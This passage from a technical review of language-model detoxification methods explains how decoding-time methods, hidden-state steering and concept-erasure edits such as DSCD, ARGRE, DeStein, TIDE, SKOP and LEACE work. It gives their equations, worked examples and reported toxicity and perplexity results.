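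LTLA cut the surrogate's perplexity for the next token by 60%, but detoxification improved only slightly. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.163 with the ordinary HMM to 0.152, and toxicity probability fell from 0.016 to 0.015. Generation took 1.14 times as long as with the unmodified model.

The paper also tested continuations of 1,000 tokens, with LTLA looking 128 tokens ahead. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity stayed at about 13.7. A second figure fell from 0.226 to 0.006. The paper labels it average toxicity, but it appears to be toxicity probability, judging by how the paper uses the same label for the shorter texts.

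These results are encouraging, since few decoding-time methods have been tested on texts this long. Yet the unmodified model scored no higher over 1,000 tokens than over 20, although a longer text has many more chances to include an insult. If Perspective scored each text as a whole, one offensive sentence among dozens of harmless ones may have had little effect on the score. The test would then show that long texts were mild overall, but not that they contained no toxic passages.

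### Contrastive decoding in 2025 and 2026

Contrastive decoding favours tokens that one model rates more highly than another. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead contrasts layers of a single model, using the logit lens to obtain next-token probabilities from intermediate layers. The "toxic" layer is the one where hidden states for a safe and an unsafe text differ most. The "safety" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's, and the "hallucination" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the final output. DSCD lowers the probabilities of tokens that the toxic and hallucination layers favour and raises those of tokens that the safety layer favours.

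On adversarial requests from the SafeEdit dataset, DSCD increased Llama-2-7B-Chat's average rate of safe responses from 57.5% to 65.9%. A faster version, which always uses the same toxic layer, reached 62.1%. These rates measure safe answers to harmful requests, so they aren't comparable with toxicity scores for continuations. In two other models, the faster version added about 5% to the running time. The layer names can also be misleading, because a layer can differ from the toxic one without being safe.

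Soft contrastive decoding (SoCD) is closer to DExperts, but changes the probabilities of fewer tokens. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small "toxic" model on hate speech. At each step, SoCD compares this model's predictions with the main model's and lowers the probabilities of only those tokens that are most likely under the toxic model relative to the main model. The more the two models' predictions differ, the more tokens it affects and the more it lowers their probabilities.

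Shao and colleagues used SoCD to rewrite toxic training text, not to filter live output. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text, its toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Detoxify, fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the kinds of toxicity covered in training. In a separate comparison, text rewritten with a prompt alone gave 0.48, and adding SoCD lowered this to 0.26. The fine-tuned model's writing became much more repetitive, with its share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 0.43 to 0.22. SoCD made almost no difference when a larger, 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting.

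## How do methods that edit hidden states during generation work?

Steering acts one stage earlier than decoding-time methods, editing the hidden states from which the model computes the logits. It needs no second language model, and most steering methods add little to the running time. The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. At the last layer, it changes only the next token's probabilities, while at lower layers it also changes the key-value cache that the model uses for later tokens.

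### Adding a vector and removing a subspace

Most steering methods use one of two edits. The first adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual choice for $v$ is the average hidden state on non-toxic text minus the average on toxic text, which is provably optimal under certain conditions. Subtracting a probe direction or a sparse-autoencoder feature is the same edit with a different vector.

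The second edit removes part of what the hidden state already contains:

$$h' = h - \beta P h, \qquad Ph = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the toxic subspace, $Ph$ is the part of $h$ in that subspace, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of $Ph$ to remove.

Take a model with two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of two words. The first coordinate is the logit of a toxic word, the second is the logit of a neutral word, and the toxic direction is $(1, 0)$. For $h = (3, 1)$, the toxic word has a probability of $e^3/(e^3 + e^1) \approx 0.88$. Removing 80% of the toxic component gives $(0.6, 1)$, and the probability falls to 0.40. Subtracting 2.4 from the first coordinate would do exactly the same for this state, but not for others:

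| Hidden state | Toxic word, no edit | 80% of component removed | 2.4 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| (−3, 1) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

Vector addition moves every state by the same distance, including harmless ones. Projection barely changes a state with a small toxic component, so it interferes less with ordinary text. However, it also shrinks a component that points away from toxicity, which makes the toxic word more likely in the last row. Projection can bring the toxic component to zero but not past it, so the toxic word in this example keeps a probability of 0.27 even at $\beta = 1$.

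### An edit at the last layer is a change to the logits

Like the subtraction of a probe direction, a projection at the last layer amounts to a change in the logits. With output matrix $W$ and logits $z$, and leaving out the offset,

$$W(h - \beta P h) = z - \beta W P h = z - \beta \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_j \cdot h)\, W v_j$$

Each $W v_j$ is a fixed list with one number per vocabulary token. The edit subtracts $k$ of these lists from the logits, each scaled by an amount that depends on the current hidden state. DExperts can raise or lower each token's logit separately, but a final-layer projection can vary only these $k$ amounts. Tokens with similar rows in $W$ therefore have their logits changed by similar amounts.

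A final-layer edit also leaves the cache unchanged, because no higher layer computes keys and values from the edited state. Like any other logit change, it can affect later steps only by changing which token is generated. The method therefore has to correct for a toxic prompt again at every token, as toxification reversal does.

Three recent methods edit the hidden state at this point. They are in effect decoding-time methods that calculate their logit changes from the model's own hidden state. They differ in how they find the directions for the edit and set its strength.

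### A subspace from gradients

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, look for directions that affect the model's output, not just directions that predict a toxicity label. They first let the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and use a masking test to find the tokens responsible for the toxicity. If $s(y)$ is a classifier's toxicity score for the continuation $y$, and $s(y^{(-t)})$ is the score with token $t$ removed or masked, the token counts as toxic when

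$$s(y) - s(y^{(-t)}) \ge \delta$$

for a fixed threshold $\delta$. An ordinary word can pass this test if the sentence is toxic only because of it. But the test can fail when toxicity is redundant. If a continuation with two slurs scores 0.98, and still scores 0.96 with either slur removed, neither slur may reach the threshold.

For each toxic token $y$, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state. With a linear output layer, this gradient is

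$$g = W_y - \sum_u p(u)\, W_u$$

where $W_y$ is the token's row in the output matrix and $p(u)$ is the model's probability for token $u$. In other words, it is the toxic token's own row minus the average row, weighted by the model's predictions. They scale the gradients to unit length, stack them into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to extract the $k$ strongest directions. The subspace therefore consists largely of the output directions of toxic words. Context enters through the masking test, which decides which words to include.

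The table shows the effect on the challenging prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score on a scale of 0 to 100, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. "SFT" marks a version with supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3 | 25.9 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
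| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 | 36.2 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 | 53.9 | 30.0 | 30.2 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 Medium to the limited capacity of small models, but this is unlikely because Lee and colleagues cut the same model's toxicity by almost half by subtracting a single probe direction at the same layer. The difference may arise because projection can't push the toxic component past zero, as subtraction can.

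Applying the projection only when a classifier predicted toxicity worked better on Mistral-7B than applying it at every step. Toxicity fell to 28.6, and perplexity rose only to 8.6. Combining the projection with ProFS, the weight-editing method, lowered toxicity to 29.7, compared with 34.8 for ProFS alone.

If the projection applies at every step, a developer can also build it into the model's weights, because $W(h - \beta Ph) = (W - \beta WP)h$. Storing $W - \beta WP$ as the output matrix gives the same logits with no extra computation during generation. Many models use the same matrix for their input embeddings, so they would need a separate, unedited copy for the input.

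### A direction for each kind of toxicity

A probe trained on all toxic comments mostly learns the most common kinds. The Jigsaw collection of 159,571 Wikipedia comments contains 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) therefore trains five probe directions, one each for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic comments. A penalty on cosine similarity keeps the directions distinct. The tokens closest to the threat direction included "kill" and "stabbing" with the penalty, but meaningless fragments without it.

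At each step, DAPI averages the last layer's hidden states over all positions and selects the direction most similar to this average. If even the highest similarity is negative, DAPI makes no edit. Otherwise, it makes a trial edit, measures how much the next-token probabilities change, and uses the result to set the final edit's strength. The trial takes little compute because the edit comes after the last layer, so the model doesn't have to process the context again.

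On the challenging prompts, DAPI lowered GPT-2 Large's average Perspective score from 0.415 to 0.089, compared with 0.224 for a single probe direction. Cho and colleagues also grouped the prompts by their main kind of toxicity and compared the methods without the adjustable strength:

| Kind of prompt | No edit | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
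| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

Using several directions helped most with threats and identity hate, as expected, but it also nearly halved the score for insults. Insults are common in the training data, so rarity can't fully explain the improvement. Directions for the named categories weren't enough on their own. In a version without the adjustable strength or the similarity penalty, dropping the "other" direction raised toxicity from 0.140 to 0.274, which is worse than using one direction for everything.

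Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 18.8, but this is weak evidence of the quality of the text DAPI produces when it intervenes. When the researchers removed the rule that skips negative similarities, perplexity rose to 21.9, so the rule was evidently preventing many edits on Wikipedia text. Four expert raters provided better evidence. They judged DAPI's continuations of 100 challenging prompts to be less toxic than the unmodified model's and about as natural.

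### A reward for each token

DAPI chooses among fixed directions. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGRE, which trains a small network to score the hidden state at each token and uses the score to decide how far to move that state.

ARGRE's training data are 2,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations from the set that Lee and colleagues built for their DPO experiment. For each pair, ARGRE subtracts the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the toxic continuation from that of the non-toxic one. The direction along which these differences vary most becomes the non-toxic direction $d_+$.

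A label on a whole continuation doesn't show how toxicity changes between the two extremes. ARGRE fills the gap with artificial hidden states. If $h^+_t$ and $h^-_t$ are the states at position $t$ in the non-toxic and toxic continuations, the intermediate states are

$$h^{\lambda}_t = h^{+}_t + \frac{\lambda}{N+1}\,\big[d_+ \cdot (h^{-}_t - h^{+}_t)\big]\, d_+, \qquad \lambda = 1, \dots, N$$

with $N = 7$ in the main experiments. Suppose the non-toxic state has a coordinate of 4 along $d_+$ and the toxic one has −4. The seven intermediate states then have coordinates 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Each neighbouring pair becomes a training example in which the less toxic side should score higher, so one labelled pair yields eight.

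These examples rest on the assumption that toxicity rises steadily along the line. The intermediate states don't correspond to any text that a person or classifier has judged. They also change only along $d_+$, so every other difference between the two continuations appears only in the last step, from the seventh intermediate state to the real toxic one.

The reward model $r$ is a network with two layers that gives each hidden state a number. The reward of a continuation is the sum over its tokens, and training minimises

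$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \Big[\sum_t r(h^{\text{less toxic}}_t) - \sum_t r(h^{\text{more toxic}}_t)\Big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_r = 0.05$. The loss falls as the less toxic member of the pair gains a higher total reward than the other.

During generation, ARGRE edits each new final-layer state in two steps. First, it compares the state's reward with $\bar r_+$, the average reward for non-toxic tokens in the training data. If the reward is lower, it moves the state along the non-toxic direction by the size of the gap:

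$$h \leftarrow h + \big(\bar r_+ - r(h)\big)\, d_+$$

If the average is 5 and the current state's reward is 2, for example, the state moves three units along $d_+$. This closes the gap exactly only if the reward rises by one unit for each unit of distance, which nothing in the training guarantees. The second step therefore improves the reward directly, with five small gradient updates:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, \nabla_h r(h), \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

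The gradient can point in any direction, so this step can also use differences that $d_+$ doesn't capture.

Xiao and colleagues tested ARGRE on the challenging prompts and compared it with ProFS and with GenARM, a decoding-time method that uses a reward model to score possible next tokens. The table shows average Detoxify scores out of 100. The perplexity columns show how predictable the continuations are to the unmodified model, before and after the full two-step edit.

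| Model | No edit | ProFS | GenARM | ARGRE, first step only | ARGRE, both steps | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 24.3 | 36.9 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 45.5 | 43.0 | 21.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 34.8 | 24.9 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
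| LLaMA-7B | 43.3 | 28.1 | 23.9 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| LLaMA-7B-SFT | 46.5 | 34.5 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 41.6 | 30.9 | 22.3 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA-30B | 41.7 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

ARGRE had the lowest toxicity on all eight models. It reduced toxicity by 62% on average, a figure the paper's introduction gives as the maximum, and by 87% on OPT. The first step alone reduced toxicity by 60% on average. At the last layer, this step adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, $W d_+$, to the logits, so most of ARGRE's success comes from a simple logit change with a well-chosen strength.

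ARGRE also seems to outperform the gradient-based projection. The two studies used different baselines, but both tested ProFS on Mistral-7B and found almost the same reduction in toxicity (30% and 31%). On that model, ARGRE reduced toxicity by 57% and the projection reduced it by 38%. On GPT-2 Medium, ARGRE reduced toxicity by 62%, while the projection had almost no effect.

The loss in fluency is harder to judge. The average perplexity of the continuations rose from about 7 to 13, but some rise is unavoidable when the original model assigned a high probability to an insult. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by only 0.5, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Generating 128 tokens with LLaMA-30B took 9.3 seconds, compared with 8.1 for the unmodified model and 18.9 for GenARM.

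On LLaMA-7B, training with seven intermediate states left toxicity 8.6 points lower than training on the original pairs alone. Increasing the number from seven to fifteen lowered it by only another 0.2. With just 100 labelled pairs, ARGRE reached a toxicity of 22.2, slightly better than GenARM with 2,000.

### Edits that change the cache

An edit below the last layer can affect later tokens through the key-value cache. If a method changes the hidden state after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, layers 11 to 32 compute their keys and values at that position from the changed state. These keys and values stay in the cache even if the method makes no further edits.

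DeStein is an early example. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, let GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic, and had GPT-4 rewrite them politely. They discarded pairs whose two versions differed a lot in likelihood, so that the comparison would reflect toxicity more than fluency. For each attention head, they then averaged the difference between the non-toxic and toxic activations over 20 pairs. During generation, DeStein adds this average $z$ to the head's output $a$:

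$$a' = a + (1 + \text{acc})\,\alpha z$$

where acc is the accuracy of a probe on that head. The idea is to edit most strongly where toxic and non-toxic text are easiest to separate. In practice, the weighting makes little difference. Accuracy runs from about 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, so the factor runs only from 1.5 to 2. The best head gets an edit just a third stronger than a head that carries no information. *CausalDetox* later found that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which heads matter anyway.

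On a mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts, DeStein cut GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203, compared with 0.270 for DExperts and 0.360 for toxification reversal. DeStein raised perplexity from 27 to 38, but perplexity with DExperts was about twice as high. DeStein added only 14% to the running time because it calculates its vectors in advance, while toxification reversal recalculates them for every token and added 73%. DeStein's results were weaker on larger models. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.539 to 0.296 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.622 to 0.437 on OPT-6.7B, where perplexity doubled.

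TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings), a newer method by Saglam and Kalogerias, edits only the prompt's embeddings, which are the input to the network's first layer. This changes the prompt's cache entries in every layer after the first, and usually in the first as well, before the model writes the final answer. TIDE needs no training or example texts, only the ability to run the model from chosen embeddings and score the result.

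Let $X$ be the matrix of prompt embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the completion the model writes from it. TIDE needs to know how to change $X$ to lower $\Phi$, but it can't calculate a gradient because the scorer may be an outside service. It estimates one by trial and error. It adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings $N$ times, lets the model write a completion each time, and computes

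$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

where $\mu$ sets the amount of noise. Noise that raised toxicity counts positively and noise that lowered it counts negatively, so $g$ points roughly toward higher toxicity. TIDE takes a step of fixed length the other way and repeats this, usually fewer than four times. It stops once the score falls below 0.5, and it pulls the embeddings back if they drift too far from the original prompt.

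The amount of noise matters because text changes in discrete steps. With greedy decoding, a tiny change to the embeddings usually leaves the completion unchanged, so every difference in the sum is zero. But with too much noise, the method tests prompts that have little to do with the original. The theory behind the estimate assumes that toxicity changes smoothly with the embeddings, which Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge they can't verify.

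In tests on four models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1 8B, TIDE had the best balance of toxicity and fluency in most settings. The tests used three completions per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them easier than the usual 25 completions at a temperature of 1. TIDE also takes a lot of computation when the first completion is toxic. With ten noisy copies per step, three steps would need more than 30 completions to produce one answer.

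### Do repeated edits build up?

TIDE determines its edit before the final answer begins, but DeStein edits every new token. Each edited token leaves altered keys and values in the cache. The next token picks up some of that change through attention, and DeStein then edits that token too. Belitsky and colleagues argue that such edits compound across layers and tokens until they damage the output, which is one reason they change the cache only once, before generation begins.

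The paper presents the argument as an intuition and doesn't measure the compounding. In 19 of 24 comparisons on reasoning tasks, its method was more accurate than a method that steers at every step, but those results don't show that compounding caused the difference. In most of the comparisons, steering at every step scored within two points of the unmodified model, which suggests that it did too little rather than too much.

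*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports the opposite result. The method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks to discourage a reasoning model from second-guessing itself. In Qwen3-1.7B, the vector is as large in magnitude as the hidden state and enters at layer 20 of 28, so it does change the cache. To isolate that effect, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again with and without the edits. For 99.1% of later tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%. In an earlier test, the vector worked as well at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first.

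Even so, a few large changes could matter. In a 1,000-token answer, the remaining 0.9% is nine tokens, and a single different word can change what the model writes next. Making fewer edits doesn't rule out damage either. On competition mathematics, the steered 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if one considers how often each method edits. Suppose each token inherits a share $c$ of the average shift in the context so far, and the method adds a new shift of size $\alpha$ at a fraction $f$ of positions. In a long text, the average shift $m$ then settles where $m = f\alpha + cm$, and the part each token inherits is

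$$cm = \frac{c f \alpha}{1 - c}$$

With $c = 0.8$, editing every token gives an inherited shift of $4\alpha$, four times the size of a single edit, while editing one token in 50 gives only $0.08\alpha$. These figures are only illustrative, because real attention is neither linear nor evenly spread. But they show that edits could build up badly if a method makes them at every token and stay negligible if it makes them at paragraph breaks.

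Other studies support the first half of this claim. Vitenko cites *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that edits at every token can make output incoherent. Cho and colleagues cite a milder result from Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), who found that once text is already under control, further edits reduce toxicity less and less and can harm fluency.

None of the detoxification studies measured the build-up directly. DeStein is the most susceptible to it because it edits attention heads throughout the network at every step, but its tests used continuations of about 20 tokens, which leave little time for a build-up to appear. DAPI, ARGRE and the gradient-based projection avoid the build-up because their edits never enter the cache.

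### Attention rerouting

An edit can also do harm within a single step by changing which parts of the context the model attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, call this attention rerouting. They study it in methods that add a steering vector $r$ to the query $q$, where the effect is easiest to isolate. The attention score of position $j$, with key $k_j$, becomes

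$$\frac{(q + \lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

If the second term were the same for every position, the softmax would cancel it out and the attention weights would not change. Steering a query therefore works only by moving attention from some tokens to others.

Suppose a question depends on a price stated earlier. If the price has an attention score of 3 and 20 unimportant tokens each have a score of 0, the price gets 50% of the attention. If the steering vector lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the others by 1, the price's share drops to 12%. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of failure when a steered model wrote that the cost of a pizza was missing from a problem that stated it.

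Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of it. The researchers found that stronger steering moved more attention from these "focus" tokens to the rest, which they call the "tail". Blocking all rerouting is not a solution, because it also blocks the steering. Removing even the few directions that explained 20% of the variation between keys eliminated most of the wanted effect.

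SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections) blocks shifts of attention from focus tokens to tail tokens, but still allows shifts from one focus token to another. It collects the differences between focus keys and tail keys on a set of ordinary tasks and finds the main directions of those differences. It then removes those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of attention heads where the vector would disturb the focus tokens most.

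The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward truthfulness and three other behaviours, such as power-seeking, and averaged the side effects over all four. Plain query steering lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 75.2% to 22.5%, while SKOP lowered it only to 66.6%. The two methods had almost the same truthfulness scores, at 66.1 and 65.9. A cautious developer would see smaller losses, because the researchers chose the strength that steered best, regardless of side effects.

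The damage grew with context length. In a separate test, the model had to find a fact hidden in a long text while being steered to put its answers in quotation marks. With plain steering, it found the fact 99.5% of the time at 1,000 tokens but 72.6% of the time at 16,000 tokens. At the longer length, it succeeded 88.2% of the time with SKOP and 97.8% without steering.

SKOP has not been tested on toxicity, and it doesn't apply directly to methods such as DeStein. Changing the hidden state alters the queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks in all the layers above at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from rerouted attention. The damage is at least as great. In the same comparison, a method that added its vector directly to the hidden state lowered mathematics accuracy to 14.0%. Some rerouting of attention may even be desirable for detoxification, since moving attention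 away from an insult in the prompt could make a hostile continuation less likely.

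## Why do representation edits made for classifiers not carry over directly?

Much of the mathematics behind steering comes from research on classifiers. In that research, a network turns each text or image into a single vector, and a small classifier uses that vector once, for example to predict someone's profession from a short biography. If the vector also encodes gender, the classifier may correctly identify male surgeons more often than female ones. Concept erasure changes the vectors so that a classifier of a given kind can no longer predict gender from them.

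A language model computes a new vector for every token and uses it to choose from tens of thousands of possible tokens. Edits made for classifiers still reduce toxicity in language models, but they compare less well with other methods than they do on classification tasks.

### Erasing a concept from one vector

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then removes the component of each vector $x$ along the classifier's weight vector $w$:

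$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

That classifier now gives every input the same score, but a new classifier can often still detect the concept because several directions may each encode part of it. INLP therefore repeatedly trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and projects again. The final edit is the product of all the projections, $P = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0$.

Every round of INLP deletes at least one dimension, along with anything else the network stored there. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure, deleted only 17 dimensions.

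LEACE aims to make vectors linearly guarded for a concept, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector.

The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average prediction. With a linear classifier, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. So if all classes share one mean, the classifier can do no better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant prediction. Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the vectors and the class labels.

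Many edits make the means equal, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that does so with the smallest mean squared change. Let $\Sigma_{XX}$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ the covariance between vectors and labels, and $M = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse. Then

$$r(x) = x - M^{+} P_{M\Sigma_{XZ}} M\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

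where $P_{M\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $M\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula subtracts the overall mean and "whitens" the vector, so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector.

Whitening makes LEACE's edit smaller than that of an orthogonal projection. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Only the first coordinate has different means in the two classes. An orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear estimate from the second coordinate, which is half that coordinate's value, for a mean squared change of 0.75.

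Belrose and colleagues measured the gender gap in a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. For each profession, they took the difference between how often the classifier was right about women and about men, then computed the root mean square of these differences. LEACE lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, so linear erasure has limits even in classification.

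### Erasure by adversarial training

SURE, a method for image classifiers, changes the network's weights instead of applying a formula to its vectors. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) designed it to remove the influence of chosen training images, called the forget set (*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*). Ideally, the network then behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch without those images.

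An image classifier has a feature extractor $G_f$, which turns the image into one vector, and a label classifier $G_y$. SURE adds a discriminator $G_d$, which tries to tell images in the forget set $D_f$ from validation images $D_{\text{val}}$ that the network has never seen. With $D_r$ as the training images to keep, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} L_y\big(G_y(G_f(x)),\, y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f \cup D_{\text{val}}} L_d\big(G_d(R(G_f(x))),\, \mathbf{1}[x \in D_f]\big)$$

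Here $L_y$ and $L_d$ are the losses for the image labels and the discriminator, $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $R$ is a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes the vector through unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. Each update therefore improves the discriminator while changing the feature extractor so that its vectors are harder for the discriminator to classify. The $L_y$ term keeps the vectors useful for labelling the remaining images.

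The discriminator has two layers, so SURE can also remove nonlinear information, but without a guarantee like LEACE's. In one test, SURE's accuracy on the forgotten images was within 1.0 percentage point of the retrained network's, while three other methods differed from it by 2.0 to 4.2 points.

SURE has to edit only one vector per image. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues instead applied the discriminator to every token in REPO, their later method for language models.

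### The same edits on a classifier and a generator

The most direct comparison comes from Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, who tested two edits on both kinds of task. Each edit moves the vectors of one class toward the other class, which stays where it is. The simpler one, mean matching, is the usual steering edit, which adds the difference between the class means. If $\mu_-$ is the mean of toxic states and $\mu_+$ the mean of non-toxic ones, a toxic state $h$ becomes

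$$h' = h + \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Singh and colleagues proved that no other affine edit of the toxic states makes the means equal with a smaller mean squared change.

The second edit also matches the covariance, so that the edited states spread out in the same way as the non-toxic ones:

$$h' = A(h - \mu_-) + \mu_+, \qquad A = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}$$

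where $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. In one dimension, $A$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose toxic states have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and non-toxic states have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Mean matching moves a toxic state at 8 to 5, which is still four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. Matching the covariance as well moves it to 3, two standard deviations above.

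The classification test used web biographies labeled by gender and by profession, with 28 professions in all. The last token's final hidden state in GPT-2 or Llama-2 represented the whole biography. The edits moved the representations of men's biographies toward those of women's, and the researchers then trained a profession classifier on the edited representations. The first four columns give the gender gap, and the last two give profession accuracy before and after covariance matching.

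| Model | No edit | LEACE | Mean matching | Mean and covariance matching | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6% | 78.3% |

LEACE and mean matching gave similar results, as expected, since both equalise only the means. Covariance matching did better in every model. One reason may be that vectors with equal means can still form clusters by gender. After covariance matching, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the share expected by chance.

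For the generation test, Singh and colleagues fitted both edits to online comments with human toxicity labels, again using the final hidden state of each comment's last token. As GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts, they applied the edits at every step where the current state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
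|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

Covariance matching had the smallest gender gap of any method in the biography test, but when it was used to detoxify GPT-2 Large, five of the six other methods had lower expected maximum toxicity. Those methods need extra training or gradient calculations during generation, which the affine edits avoid. This difference in ranking is better evidence of a transfer problem than the percentage reductions, which measure different things. Covariance matching cut GPT-2's gender gap by 58%, and it cut GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity by 26% and its toxicity probability by 64%.

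Singh and colleagues suggest that the edits may have fallen short because they were fitted to the last tokens of comments but applied at every generation step. They also mention that the edits are linear. They didn't test either explanation, but one result supports the first: comparing distances to the two means worked better than a trained classifier for choosing which states to edit during generation. A classifier fitted closely to the ends of comments could easily be unreliable in the middle of a sentence.

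The layer at which the edit is made may matter too. Mean matching makes a fixed addition at the last layer, so it changes the logits by the same amounts whenever it applies, whereas DExperts calculates new amounts for each context.

### One vector and a stream of vectors

LEACE guarantees equal means only for the data used to fit it. Suppose the toxic and non-toxic means differ by $(2, 0)$ at the end of a comment but by $(1, 1)$ halfway through. LEACE fitted to the endings would delete the first coordinate, leaving a difference of $(0, 1)$ halfway through. Mean matching fitted to the same endings would leave a difference of $(-1, 1)$ there.

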